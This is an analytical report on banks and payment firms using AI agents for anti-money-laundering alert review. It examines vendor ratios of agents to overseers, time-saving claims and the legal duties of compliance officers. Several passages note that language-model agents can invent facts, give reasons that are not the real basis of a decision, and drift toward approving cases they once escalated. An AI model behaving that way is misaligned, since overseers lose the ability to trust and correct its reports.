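# AI agents in anti-money-laundering and compliance monitoring, overseen by small human teams

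## How compliance monitoring works and why firms are giving it to AI agents

Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules require banks and other financial firms to watch for customers who move the proceeds of crime and to report their suspicions to the authorities. Most of the daily work is reading alerts. Software scans payments, customer records, staff messages and trades, and flags anything that matches a pattern of concern. A person then reads each alert and decides whether it points to a real problem, which it usually does not. Some firms now give that reading to AI agents, which are language models that have a goal and a set of tools, such as access to the customer database and the case file, and carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. A smaller number of people, the overseers, review, sample, correct or stop the agents' work.

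### One deposit, from rule to report

American banks must report cash transactions that total more than $10,000 in a day. Splitting cash into smaller sums to avoid that report is a crime called structuring, even when the money comes from a legal source. In *AML Transaction Monitoring*, the software developer Holloran (2026) gives a simplified rule for detecting it, which raises an alert when a customer makes three or more cash deposits of between $8,000 and $10,000 within ten days. A customer who deposits $9,500 in cash on a Monday, $9,000 that Wednesday and $8,700 the following Tuesday would trigger the alert with the third deposit. A real bank runs dozens of these rules, covering patterns such as money that arrives and leaves at once, wires to high-risk countries, and activity that doesn't fit the customer's stated job.

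The alert contains only the name of the rule, the three deposits and their total of $27,200. It joins a queue for Level 1 review, where an analyst checks the account history and the customer's file for an innocent explanation. If the customer runs a food truck and deposits the takings every few days, the analyst notes this in a line or two and closes the alert. The analyst escalates the alert if the file describes a salaried office worker with no obvious source of cash.

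At Level 2 the alert becomes a case, and an investigator spends much longer on it, following the money out of the account, looking for linked accounts and earlier alerts, and writing up what the activity seems to be. The AML officer, who runs the firm's AML programme, or a delegate then decides whether to close the case or file a suspicious activity report (SAR). In the United States the bank sends the report to FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects SARs, generally within 30 days of detecting the facts, and may not tell the customer that the report exists. KPMG's *FinCEN FAQs on suspicious activity reporting* notes that American law does not require a firm to document a decision not to file, so that decision can leave much less of a record.

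After analysts close alerts and cases, a quality checker re-examines a share of them to see whether they were handled correctly. An internal auditor from outside the compliance department examines whether the whole system works. Banks call this division of work the three lines of defence. The business and its operations staff are the first line, compliance is the second and audit is the third, though in practice the border between the first two varies a good deal. 1LoD's *The 2025 Financial Crime Benchmarking Survey & Report* (2025), which covers some 25 mostly large banks and was co-sponsored by a software vendor, found that 64% of them had AML compliance teams of more than 100 people and that 89% had their AML operations independently reviewed once a year.

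If the analyst escalates the food truck, an investigator loses some hours and then closes the case. Closing a real launderer's alert is a harder mistake to catch, because nobody looks at that alert again unless a quality checker happens to select it.

### What else lands in the queue

In know your customer (KYC) work, a reviewer checks who the customer is, who really owns it if it is a company, and where the money comes from. This happens when an account opens and again at intervals that depend on the customer's risk. The reviewer reads identity documents, ownership records, search results and notes from the last review, then assigns a risk rating and sometimes lists questions for the customer. Software can reduce this work at the start. *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), from Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA, describes a large bank whose system scores each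 new application as pass, reject or review, and sends only those marked for review to a person.

Sanctions screening compares the names of customers and the parties to each payment with government lists of people and firms the bank may not deal with. Each possible match shows the two names side by side, with any birth dates, nationalities and addresses on record. A reviewer must then decide whether, for example, the José García paying his rent is the José García on the list. Banks run similar checks for bad press and for politicians and other public office holders, who carry a higher risk of bribery. According to 1LoD, these checks produce huge numbers of queries that staff must clear by hand.

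Firms that trade in financial markets also monitor their own staff for insider dealing, price manipulation and other market abuse. This is a separate field from AML, with its own teams and regulators, but reviewers work through a queue of alerts in much the same way. Systems scan emails, chats and transcribed phone calls, often against long lists of suspect words and phrases, and the reviewer sees an excerpt containing the phrase that triggered the alert. Trade monitoring flags patterns of orders, such as large orders that a trader places and then cancels to move the price. To judge these orders, a reviewer may have to reconstruct the state of the market at the time, so a trade alert can take far longer to review than a chat alert.

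1LoD's *The 2026 Surveillance Benchmarking Survey & Report* (2026), also co-sponsored by a vendor, cites one global bank's estimate that an institution like itself might see 650,000 message alerts a year and about a tenth as many trade alerts. In the survey, 80% of firms had 20 or fewer full-time staff reviewing message alerts each day. At the bank's estimated volume, 20 people would each have to clear about 150 message alerts per working day. 1LoD infers that firms rely heavily on automatic filters and sampling to reduce the load, so software was already disposing of many alerts before firms began discussing AI agents. Three in ten firms had no dedicated testing or quality staff in their surveillance function.

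Shield, a company that sells message-monitoring software, cites a higher number. *Shield adds AI agents to AmplifAI compliance suite* (Tarre, 2026) reports the company's claim that the average financial institution generates about one million Level 1 alerts a year and that fewer than 0.02% of them, or under 200, go beyond that first review. A Shield press release on the website of the radio station KBEW 98 Country attributes the 0.02%, along with an estimate of nearly 50,000 analyst hours a year at the average firm, to an April 2026 survey by the accounting firm PwC. These figures come to about three minutes per alert, which is believable for a chat message. However, Shield is a vendor quoting industry data in an announcement of an agent that closes alerts, and the 0.02% excludes any alerts that reviewers should have passed on but didn't.

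### Why most alerts are innocent

The usual claim about AML payment monitoring is that nine in ten alerts are false positives, meaning they turn out to be innocent. Holloran gives the best recent version of this claim, a range of 85 to 95%, but warns that the numbers come mostly from vendors and consultants and vary a lot from bank to bank. Other figures also suggest that most alerts are false positives. Sanction Scanner's *AI Powered Transaction Monitoring*, a vendor's article, cites an estimate by the consultancy Everest Group that only 2 to 4% of alerts merit escalation and a SAR. In trade monitoring, one global head of surveillance told 1LoD that the bank was still trying to cut false positives from 99% of alerts to 95%, and doubted that this was worth much.

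*The state of AML compliance in 2026*, a survey by the market-research firm Liminal, reports that only a quarter of banks have a false-positive rate above 40%. That is hard to reconcile with nine in ten unless the surveys count different things, which they may well do. One bank might count every alert that does not end in a SAR as a false positive, while another counts only the alerts that should never have fired. The 85 to 95% range is better supported, but it is not a sound basis for staffing plans unless a firm has measured its own queue. All these figures also depend on reviewers' own decisions, so if an analyst wrongly closes an alert about real wrongdoing, it is counted as a false positive.

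Even an accurate rule will flag mostly innocent customers, because launderers are rare. Suppose a bank has a million customers and one in 10,000 is laundering money, which makes 100 launderers. A rule that is 99% accurate flags 99 of them, but it also flags 1% of the 999,900 innocent customers, or about 10,000 people. Roughly 99% of its alerts are therefore false. A rule that is 99.9% accurate would still flag about ten innocent customers for every launderer, so about nine in ten of its alerts would be false.

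In practice, monitoring rules are blunt, and the incentives keep them that way. A missed launderer can bring an enormous fine, while a thousand extra alerts only take up analysts' time. EY's *Rethinking transaction monitoring for AML* describes how alerts build up as a bank adds a rule after new guidance from the regulator, then tightens a threshold after an audit finding. Each step makes sense by itself. Loosening the rules again is risky, because, as RegTech Analyst's *How to fine-tune transaction monitoring rules for AML* points out, rules that are too narrow or out of date miss real crime. Poor data also causes false alerts, since a rule that compares a customer's payments with expected behaviour relies on a profile that may be years old.

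### Rules, models and agents

People in the industry use "AI" for several different tools, and the differences matter for how much a person can leave to them.

The structuring rule above is fixed, and anyone can read it and see exactly why it fired. A predictive model instead learns from past cases which combinations of features went with suspicious activity, and gives each customer or alert a risk score. The bank can then put high scores at the top of the queue or suppress low ones. Chartis Research's *The third era of alert adjudication* treats this scoring and suppression as the second generation of alert-handling tools, so some form of automatic closure is not new.

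Predictive models can help a lot. The HKMA reports that one global bank, which monitors over a billion transactions a month and filed more than 137,000 SARs in 2025, used such a system to cut false positives by 60% and detect two to four times as much suspicious activity. But someone still has to read all the remaining alerts. If 95 of every 100 alerts were false before, 38 false ones would remain, along with 10 to 20 real ones.

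An AI agent takes over the reading. It opens the alert, queries the account history, checks the customer's file, searches for news, writes up its findings, and recommends an outcome or closes the alert itself. This makes it far more flexible than a score, but harder to check. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) lists the hazards of letting a language model write freely: it can invent facts, fail to show where its evidence came from, and give reasons that are not the ones behind its decision. Fixed rules can produce bad alerts, but they don't have these faults.

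Banks use conventional monitoring systems, machine learning and agents together. One regional bank among the HKMA's cases keeps its conventional system, uses a machine-learning model to rank the alerts, and has been testing agents that draft investigation reports. Agents were still the least common of the three in 2025, when *AI in Financial Crime and Compliance* (2025), a Chartis Research study co-branded with the vendor Hawk, surveyed 125 banks. In AML transaction monitoring, 65% used machine learning and 11% used agents. In case management and investigations, 75% used machine learning and 21% used agents. But 84% planned to spend more on agents within two to three years. According to 1LoD, by 2026 vendors were offering services in which agents replace Level 1 analysts, and mid-sized banks were the main buyers.

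How much such a service saves depends on how people oversee it. With a human in the loop, the agent prepares the alert and a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, decisions go ahead while a person watches, samples and can intervene. Shield's agent for closing alerts can work in the second way. It closes alerts where it finds no risk, records its reasoning and lets staff reopen them, with quality checks that each firm configures. At a million alerts a year, keeping a human in the loop still means a million approvals. Each may be quicker, but a handful of people cannot give that many carefully. 1LoD complains that this kind of human review merely moves the bottleneck one step down the line. That is right about throughput, but it doesn't address whether anyone would notice if the agent were closing the wrong alerts.

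### The pressure behind the change

The work is slow, and most of it is still manual. In 1LoD's survey of AML and KYC departments, 94% of banks named the manual workload as a main challenge, and 60% relied on manual intervention for more than half their processes. Liminal found that 53% of respondents spend an hour or more on each alert and a quarter spend at least four hours.

All those hours produce a small number of suspicious activity reports (SARs). Banking Exchange's *FinCEN underestimates time required to file suspicious activity report* describes a dispute over how long each one takes. FinCEN had estimated 1.98 hours per SAR, counting only the work of producing, reviewing and filing the report. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, surveyed banks and got 21.41 hours. Banks have an interest in a high number, but a rough calculation supports it. If 2 to 4% of alerts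 lead to a SAR and each alert takes an hour to read, a bank spends 25 to 50 hours reading alerts for every SAR it files. Official figures on the wider cost of compliance are scarce. Orrick's *Treasury requests comment on proposed voluntary survey of BSA/AML compliance costs* (2026) reports that the US Treasury only proposed a survey of those costs in April 2026, and will start with money services businesses, not banks.

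Agents are one of several possible remedies. Regulators can ask for less, and FinCEN has issued guidance meant to stop firms from "needlessly expending resources" on work that does not help law enforcement. Firms can also repair their data, since a stale or incomplete customer file will cause an agent the same trouble it causes an analyst. Of Liminal's respondents, 27% named integration with existing banking systems as their biggest monitoring problem, while 16% named false positives. Bacudo (2026), in *Banks boost AI surveillance but operational gaps stay*, reports that despite spending on AI, the firms 1LoD surveyed on staff monitoring have seen no meaningful improvement in false positives since 2024.

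Agents appeal to firms because they can make alerts cheaper to review, even if the alerts themselves don't improve. 1LoD attributes most of the cost and effort of staff surveillance to Level 1 review, and 89% of the firms in its report called budgets or staffing a medium or high challenge. One global head of surveillance said that teams were at capacity, that benefits were hard to quantify, and that the only easy way to get more money was to promise the bank that "we will turn FTE [full-time staff] into technology".

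## What firms report and what their ratios of agents to people mean

Firms that use agents for compliance work often report a ratio of agents or tasks to people, such as 20 agents to one person, or millions of tasks with one human in the loop. These ratios are hard to compare, and outsiders can learn nothing about oversight from some of them. Reported time savings are easier to interpret, though nearly all the figures come from the firms themselves or from companies that sell the agents.

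### Revolut's nine agents

One of the largest reported deployments is at Revolut, a London-founded banking app with more than 70 million customers. The fullest account is *Revolut on the Inference Frontier*, a case study by Nebius, which supplies computing power for the agents. A team under the data scientist Rodolphe Cambier built nine agents for Revolut's financial crime division. The agents screen customers against sanctions lists and analyse transaction histories, and they can search the web and contact customers. Each month they work through two million tasks concerning about 700,000 customers. A person used to have to handle a money-laundering investigation at up to six points. Nebius puts the number now at "close to only one".

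Cambier thinks a firm can't simply add AI to a process designed for people, and the team rebuilt this one. Customers may take weeks to answer a question, so a case must be able to wait without holding up the investigator. The agents work in stages, using structured data to narrow down what matters before a language model reads anything long. They keep their evidence and intermediate reasoning so a person can replay a decision later. The team started with the leading proprietary models and expected prices to fall. Costs rose instead as usage grew, so the team moved to Kimi K2.5, an open model that did the work for roughly a third of the price.

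In December 2026 Nebius's chief marketing officer, Lindsey Irvine, told a Fortune conference, in a session presented by Nebius, that Revolut has "a team of agents doing that work with one human in the loop". Lichtenberg (2026), *Nebius CMO says Revolut’s AI agents now handle 2 million anti-money-laundering tasks*, covered the talk, and its headline mentioned both the two million monthly tasks and "a single human in the loop". Revolut gave Fortune no statement for the article. The article also reports that a Milan court had put the bank's Italian operations under judicial administration for a year over its AML controls.

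The case study supports the claim that about one person works on a typical investigation, which is much weaker than the headline's literal meaning that one employee oversees everything. In a full-time month of about 160 hours, or 576,000 seconds, that employee would have to deal with 3.5 tasks every second without a break, which is too fast for anyone to read an alert, let alone judge it. Different investigations can go to different people, and Nebius doesn't say how many people there are.

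Revolut's human team could be small or large, depending on how many customers come under investigation. If 1% of the 700,000 customers do in a given month, and the one remaining human touch takes 20 minutes, the work takes about 2,300 hours, or 15 full-time staff. If 10% do, Revolut needs nearly 150. "Close to only one" is true in both cases. The comparison with the past is also a little generous, because "up to six" is a maximum and "close to only one" sounds like an average. If the old average was three, Revolut has removed two thirds of the touches rather than five sixths.

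It is also unclear what the one human does. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists several jobs called "human in the loop", including approving a plan, confirming a transaction, watching a stream of activity and investigating an incident afterwards. If an agent has already done something irreversible before it asks, it calls the exchange notification, not control. Nebius writes that a human at Revolut is ultimately accountable for every decision that affects a customer, and also that the agents "monitor and act against risky activity". A person can be accountable for an action without having seen it beforehand.

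Irvine also credited the agents with raising the precision of Revolut's fraud predictions by more than 21%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that turn out to be fraud. If ten in every 100 flagged payments had been fraudulent, a 21% rise would make it about twelve. In the case study, however, the gain came from PRAGMA, a separate model that Revolut trained on 40 billion events from 25 million users. PRAGMA finds patterns in transactions and does not investigate alerts, so its results don't show how well the nine agents perform.

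### McKinsey's 20 agents per person

The consultancy McKinsey gives a more general ratio in *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime*, which ANI's *Agentic AI can improve detection of finance-related crimes* covered as new in November 2025. McKinsey says each practitioner "can typically 'supervise' 20 or more AI agent workers". It puts the resulting productivity gain at 200 to 2,000 percent, compared with 15 to 20 percent for tools that only assist an analyst. It supports these ranges only with the phrase "our experience shows". The article doesn't give the number of cases or an error rate, or explain what counts as one agent.

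A gain of 200% triples each person's output, and a gain of 2,000% multiplies it by 21. A bank with 100 analysts would therefore need either about 33 people or about five for the same work, which is too wide a range to plan with. The upper figure seems to restate the ratio of agents to people. If one person supervises 20 agents and each agent does the work of one analyst, that person produces as much as 20 analysts, and one of McKinsey's captions does refer to a 20-fold increase. In that case, the 2,000% comes from multiplication and not necessarily from measurements at a bank.

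Another of McKinsey's figures makes the upper end hard to believe. The article recommends keeping people for the most complex exceptions and escalations, typically less than 15 to 20% of the total. Suppose a bank has 1,000 cases that used to take an hour each, and people still handle 150 of them at that speed. Even if the other 850 now take no human time, staff still spend 150 hours on the work, which makes them 6.7 times as productive. If they handle 200 cases, they are five times as productive. To be 21 times as productive, they could handle no more than about 48 cases at the old speed, with no time left for sampling closed cases or correcting the agents.

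The cases that agents pass to people are also the difficult ones, which tend to take longer than average. The limit isn't strict, because agents can help with those cases by gathering the evidence. Still, McKinsey's own description of the work fits a gain of three to seven times much better than a gain of 21 times.

McKinsey's *Agentic AI will shake up banking, shrinking global profit pools*, which is about banking as a whole, reports smaller gains. It puts the reduction in manual work from early uses of agents at 30 to 50%. Halving the work doubles each person's output, a gain of 100%, which is still below the lowest gain in the other McKinsey article.

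The ratio has also changed as others repeat it. FinTech Global's *AI agents move from pilot to workforce in bank compliance*, which draws on a post by the vendor Duna, attributes a range of 15 to 20 agents per person to McKinsey, whose article gave 20 as the minimum. Neither version has data behind it, so it is hard to say which is closer to the truth.

Even with better data, the ratio of agents to people would not measure how much work each person supervises, because an agent doesn't do a fixed amount of work. A manager of 20 analysts has a limited amount to supervise, since each analyst can read only so many alerts in a day, but a bank can run one copy of an agent in the morning and a thousand in the afternoon. Revolut's figures of nine agents and two million tasks a month work out to one task per agent every 12 seconds, day and night. An agent that has to search the web and go through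 a transaction history will often need longer than that, so nine is probably the number of agent designs, with many copies of each running at once.

A bank can also change its ratio of agents to people by dividing the work differently. McKinsey describes squads in which one agent retrieves documents, another does research and a third criticises the output. A bank that splits a single agent into these three triples its ratio, although the work and the supervision stay the same. The critic is counted among the supervised agents, although a bank would count a person who did the same checking as a supervisor.

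### Five measures of the same team

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. A bank has 10,000 alerts a month, 20 agents and four overseers who each work 160 hours. In one possible arrangement, the agents close 8,500 alerts by themselves and escalate 1,500. The overseers read all the escalated alerts and a 5% sample of the closed ones, or 1,925 alerts in total. In another, the agents only make recommendations, and an overseer has to approve all 10,000.

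| Measure | Agents close, people sample | People approve everything |
|---|---|---|
| Agents per person | 5 | 5 |
| Cases per person per month | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Human touches per case | 0.19 | 1 |
| Human minutes per case | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Share of cases a person sees | 19% | 100% |

*Agents per person* is the number of agents divided by the number of overseers. It does not measure the amount of work. If the bank starts 80 more copies of its agents to clear the same alerts sooner, the ratio rises from 5 to 25 and nothing else in the table changes.

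*Cases per person* is the number of cases the whole system completes in a period, divided by the number of overseers. This at least measures work, but it doesn't show how hard the work is or how much of it the overseers do. An overseer responsible for 2,500 chat alerts a month has a very different workload from one responsible for 2,500 reviews of company ownership. The figure also depends on what the firm counts as a case. Revolut's would fall by almost two thirds if it counted customers instead of tasks.

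*Human touches per case*, the measure behind Revolut's "close to only one", is the average number of times a person handles a case. It doesn't show what each touch was for or how long it lasted, which could be a single click or a whole afternoon. Some of Revolut's old touchpoints may have been handovers that only moved a case between queues, and others may have been a second person checking the first person's decision. Removing either kind lowers the measure by the same amount, but removing a handover saves time at little risk, while removing a second check takes away a chance to catch a mistake.

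*Human minutes per case* is the total time people spend divided by the number of all cases. It comes closest to what the bank pays for, but it doesn't show how that time is distributed. Both of the bank's arrangements use 3.8 minutes per case. People spend about 20 minutes on each alert they read and none on the rest when they sample, but less than four minutes on each alert when they approve everything.

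*The share of cases a person sees* is the percentage that someone opens, before or after the decision. It doesn't measure how carefully they look. Even if people see 100% of cases, an overseer with under four minutes per alert may well miss a bad recommendation that they would have caught in 20 minutes. It also doesn't show which cases people see. In the sampling arrangement, the 19% consists mostly of alerts that the agents had already escalated. People see only 5% of the alerts that the agents closed, and any launderer the agents wrongly cleared is among those closed alerts.

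If a firm published only two of these figures, the most useful would be the minutes per case and the share of cases that people see. Dividing the first by the second gives the time an overseer spends on each case they open. Even this doesn't show whether overseers notice errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that firms set a maximum load for each reviewer at each level of risk, and track approvals per hour, time spent on each item, how often reviewers overrule the agents, and how many deliberately planted errors they catch. When the load exceeds the maximum, the firm has to slow the system down, pause the less important agents or add reviewers. Nebius gives none of these figures for Revolut.

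### Time saved

The smallest reported time saving comes from the payments company Stripe, which built its agents on Amazon's cloud. Phillippi and Cui (2026), in *Production-grade AI agents for financial compliance*, report that the agents cut the handling time of compliance reviews by 26%, with people still making the final decisions. That lets a reviewer get through about 35% more cases in the same time. The agents also received helpfulness ratings of over 96%, although a reviewer can find a wrong answer helpful. Both writers work at Stripe, so this is the company's account of its own system.

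First National Bank of Omaha (FNBO), an American bank with $34.6 billion in assets, uses agents for sanctions alerts and for enhanced due diligence, the fuller check that higher-risk customers receive. Investigators used to gather information by hand from several systems, according to the bank's AML officer, David Dawson, in *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage*, published by the vendor, Nasdaq Verafin. The vendor reports that the agents halved the time spent on these alerts. Crosman (2026), in *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*, reports the bank's claim as halving the time needed to research alerts, which is a smaller saving if research is only part of the work. For example, if an alert takes an hour and research accounts for 40 minutes of it, halving the research saves a third of the total.

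Another figure from FNBO is one of the few given in minutes, though it covers fraud cases and comes from a different vendor. According to Pindrop's *How Fraud Assist Brought AI Efficiency to FNBO’s Fraud Case Investigation*, its tool saves 11 to 13 minutes per case, or 35 to 40%. If the percentage refers to time per case, a review that took about half an hour now takes about 20 minutes. The bank's investigators handled 42% more cases, a somewhat smaller increase than the time saved would allow, perhaps because they also have other work.

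*Co-Investigator AI* (2025) reports an estimated time saving of 61% in drafting suspicious activity reports. The estimate comes from six experienced investigators at a large fintech company, who read drafts written by the system and rated how much time each could save them. It covers only the writing, which comes after most of the investigation is over. The investigators also rated how completely the drafts covered the necessary elements, with an average of 70% overall and up to 87% for certain types of crime.

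Bank of Singapore (2025) announced a much larger saving. Before the bank accepts a wealthy client, a relationship manager has to write a report on where the client's money came from. The report used to take ten days to write and takes an hour with an agent. The manager still has to gather and upload the documents before the agent starts, then review the draft and pass it to an internal team.

The bank's parent, OCBC, has since introduced HELIOS, a platform of agents that covers much more of the process, from collecting data on prospective customers to mapping their connections. OCBC (2026) gives the time to open a private banking account as 15 business days, against an industry median of about six weeks. Even after the bank had cut the report from ten days to an hour, opening an account still took three weeks. Customers have to find their documents, and people have to read and approve the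 file. Loretta Yuen, OCBC's head of legal and compliance, described the 15 days as a median that the bank is "targeting", so the figure is partly an ambition. When the bank announced HELIOS in July 2026, roughly 50 clients had completed the process and about a quarter of the relationship managers were using it, according to Reuters.

The highest figures come with the least detail. Bretton AI, a vendor, reports that its agents cut alert handling time by 90% at Meso, a small company that helps people move between ordinary money and cryptocurrency. It lists a tenfold increase in capacity as a separate result, but a team that needs a tenth of the time per alert can handle ten times as many. *Mind the gaps*, a paper from KPMG, which sells outsourced compliance services to banks, draws on interviews with 20 American compliance managers. It reports that tools for summarising cases have cut preparation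 from 45 minutes to seconds. The investigator still has to read the summary and check it against the evidence, so the time people spend on each case can't have fallen by nearly that much.

Some announcements are only forecasts. In May 2026 FIS, a large supplier of banking software, announced an agent, developed with Anthropic, that "will compress" AML investigations from hours to minutes. BMO and Amalgamated Bank were to be among the first to use it. By October FIS was offering it to all American banks, according to FinTech Global's *FIS opens AML agent to non-clients as alert volumes soar* (2026).

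Stripe's and FNBO's figures are the most useful for planning because they come from named firms and measure the time it takes to handle a case. The time saved ranges from about a quarter to a half, which makes each person 1.35 to 2 times as productive. This is close to McKinsey's lower estimate and far below 20 times. A bank that has not measured its own agents should probably expect similar gains if people still decide each case. Savings could be larger if agents close alerts by themselves, but they would come partly from less human review, so the two arrangements are not comparable.

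### Cost and backlogs

The broadest evidence on cost comes from the Chartis Research survey of banks. Of the banks surveyed, 26% had expected lower costs to be among their top five benefits from AI, but 77% listed them among the benefits they got. In AML, 71% had saved money in the previous year. But these answers cover all kinds of AI, and far more of the banks used machine learning than agents, so most of the savings probably came from machine learning.

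In the survey, only 42% of banks reported that AI let them handle more work with the same resources, although 74% had expected it to. Agents might help most with backlogs, because a bank can start more copies whenever the queue grows, but neither FNBO nor Stripe has published the length of its queue before and after it introduced them. To show whether backlogs fell, a firm would also need to report its escalation rate, because agents can empty the Level 1 queue by sending more alerts to Level 2, where each one takes longer.

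Banks use the saved time differently. FNBO uses it for deeper analysis, with up to 50% more investigator capacity available for that work, according to Nasdaq Verafin. Many of the managers KPMG interviewed want more output from their existing staff, because cutting staff in this field can bring trouble with regulators. Executives are more interested in savings. A bank can use a freed hour to shorten the queue, investigate more thoroughly or reduce its payroll, but a business case that counts the same hour toward more than one of these will be too optimistic.

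Revolut's saving of two thirds is for an open model relative to the proprietary models it used before, so it doesn't show how the agents' cost compares with that of human reviewers. A full comparison would also include the cost of building and testing the agents and paying people to check them.

Few firms have got far enough to make that comparison. FinTech Global cites research by the consultancy Capgemini in which only 10% of financial institutions had deployed agents at scale. In the Chartis Research survey, 5% of banks used AI of any kind at scale in AML transaction monitoring. The published results therefore come from early users, mostly those willing to appear in a vendor's publicity. Banks that tried agents and gave up, and especially their vendors, have little reason to write about it.

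### Consistency and accuracy

Consistency is a plausible benefit. Dawson complained that under FNBO's old process, investigators began with different information, depending on what they had found in each system. An agent that runs the same searches every time would fix that. Bank of Singapore makes a similar argument about its reports, which used to vary with the relationship manager's experience. But both banks describe more uniform paperwork, and neither has published a test of whether similar customers now get the same decision. Only about a third of the banks in the Chartis Research survey listed more consistent, higher-quality investigations among their top five benefits.

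A bank could test an agent's consistency quite easily, by giving it the same alert several times or by comparing its decisions on near-identical alerts. It would have to repeat the test because agents can drift. FinTech Global warns that they can start approving cases they previously escalated. The test would not catch an agent that makes the same mistake every time.

The accuracy claims are the weakest, because most of them count only false positives. The managers KPMG interviewed said that agents eliminate 80 to 90% of false-positive sanctions alerts, and Bretton AI claims a 95% decrease in the false positives that people at Meso have to handle. An agent that closed every alert without reading it would score 100% on both measures. Judging accuracy also requires the miss rate, the share of truly suspicious alerts that the agents wrongly closed, but neither source gives one. The banks' answers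 to Chartis have the same limitation, since the survey defined better detection accuracy as fewer false positives.

Other claims are difficult to interpret. Pindrop advertises a 50% lift in decision accuracy at FNBO. If this means that the share of correct decisions rose by half, then investigators had been getting at least a third of their cases wrong, because accuracy that started above two-thirds would now exceed 100%. Pindrop may mean something else. Bank of Singapore says the accuracy of its reports has improved substantially but gives no number.

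Revolut's US CEO, Cetin Duransoy, makes the boldest claim in American Banker's *AI beats humans at transaction monitoring, Revolut US CEO says*, where he says that AI performs "statistically significantly better than human reviews". A statistically significant difference is one that chance alone would rarely produce, but it can still be tiny. Suppose people and agents each review 200,000 alerts, and people get 5.2% wrong while agents get 5.0% wrong. The difference would be clearly significant, but it amounts to two alerts in every thousand. At two million tasks a month, Revolut has enough data to detect differences of that size.

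Duransoy published no figures, so the advantage could be this size or much larger. He said that Revolut's human reviewers now look into "much more complex cases". If the comparison dates from after that change, the people would have made more mistakes than the agents even if both were equally good at the job, because the people had harder cases.

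## What the law requires of the people in charge

Banks can't leave all of their AML work to agents, even if agents make fewer mistakes than human reviewers, as Revolut's US chief executive believes. The United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong all require banks to put particular people in charge of their AML controls, and some of those people risk fines, bans or prison. But very few rules require a person to read a particular alert. The law restricts agents least in closing alerts as innocent, which is most of the work.

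### The American AML programme

FinCEN's rule for banks, 31 CFR 1020.210, requires an AML programme to have five parts: internal controls, independent testing, staff training, procedures for understanding and monitoring customers, and at least one named individual who coordinates and monitors compliance from day to day. That individual, the AML officer, must be human, but none of the five parts prohibits the officer from running a department made up mostly of AI agents.

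The bank's own staff or an outside party can do the independent testing, as long as they don't test their own work. The team that writes an agent's instructions therefore can't be its independent tester. Adding a second agent to criticise the first doesn't meet the requirement if the same team runs both. The bank rule sets no interval for these tests, but FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, requires most securities brokers to test every calendar year under its Rule 3310.

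Since January 2021 the underlying statute has also required "persons in the United States", within reach of the regulators, to establish, maintain and enforce the programme. A company counts as a person in law, so this doesn't require a human to read every alert, but it does make it hard to argue that the software or a vendor abroad is in charge.

A bank has 30 days to file a SAR after it first detects facts that may justify one. If it can't identify a suspect, it gets up to 60 days. For urgent matters, such as ongoing laundering, it must also telephone law enforcement immediately. American bank examiners don't count the days from an alert alone, because someone still has to review it. Agents make the start date less clear. Suppose an agent concludes in writing on 1 March that a customer's deposits look like structuring, and an investigator first opens the file on 25 March. If the agent's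 conclusion counts as detection, the bank has six days left. The rule doesn't settle whether it counts, so a cautious bank would start from the agent's conclusion.

American law also allows penalties against individual officers and employees who wilfully break these rules. In 2014 FinCEN imposed a $1 million penalty on Thomas Haider, the former chief compliance officer of the money transfer company MoneyGram, over failures in its AML programme. Haider settled in 2017 for $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work at money transmitters.

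FinCEN proposes to replace the programme rule in its *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), which was open for comment until 9 June. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026), examiners would judge separately whether a firm has designed a proper programme and whether it carries the programme out, and they would give more weight to results than to technical compliance. Firms would also direct more resources to higher-risk customers. That would help a bank justify giving its low-risk alerts to agents, provided it can show that the alerts are low-risk.

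The existing rule still applies in December 2026. A tracker from the accounting firm BDO (2026) listed the new rule as a proposal in August, and K2 Integrity's *FinCEN AML/CFT Proposed Rule* (2026) notes that it would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issues the final version. For investment advisers, however, FinCEN has delayed the AML programme and SAR requirements until January 2028.

### Model guidance that leaves out agents

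From 2011, American banks managed the risks of their models according to SR 11-7, guidance from the Federal Reserve. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators, the OCC and the FDIC, replaced it and a 2021 statement on models used in AML work. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is not enforceable, and the regulators expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. FNBO, with $34.6 billion, is just above that threshold.

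The SR 26-2 guidance on model risk management excludes simple fixed rules, and a footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". If a bank flags deposits with a fixed rule, ranks the alerts with a machine-learning score and gives them to an agent to read, the guidance covers only the score, although the agent is the hardest of the three to check. The regulators plan to ask for information about generative and agentic AI, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

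Regulators still expect a bank to choose suitable controls for AI agents, even though the footnote leaves them outside the guidance, and they can act against unsafe practices or violations of law. Much of the guidance would suit an agent anyway. It recommends "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who understand the model, are independent of its developers and have enough standing to get it changed. It also recommends that banks validate vendors' products, even when the vendor won't show them the code. A bank that skipped both for its agents because of the footnote would struggle to defend that choice after a serious failure.

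### Staff messages under FINRA's Rule 3110

FINRA's Rule 3110, the main American rule on staff surveillance, comes closer than the bank rules to requiring that a person read the material being monitored. A brokerage firm must assign every registered employee to a supervisor. A registered principal, a manager who has qualified to supervise, must review the firm's correspondence and internal messages, although the firm can decide how much to review based on risk. Merely opening a message doesn't count as reviewing it. The record must identify the reviewer, the message, the date and any action taken on a significant problem.

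The principal may delegate parts of this review to people who aren't registered but remains responsible for all of it. FINRA wrote that provision with junior staff in mind, and whether it also covers delegating to an AI agent is an open question. If it does, a principal whose firm uses an agent like Shield's is responsible for every message alert the agent closes, including those no person opens.

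### What the European Union reserves for people

The most explicit rules will come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), which applies to most firms from 10 July 2027. Each firm must have a compliance manager, who sits on its management board and ensures that the AML controls get enough people and equipment. It must also have a compliance officer, who runs the controls day to day and sends suspicious activity reports to the national financial intelligence unit, the EU counterpart of FinCEN. One person can hold both posts if the firm's size and risks justify it.

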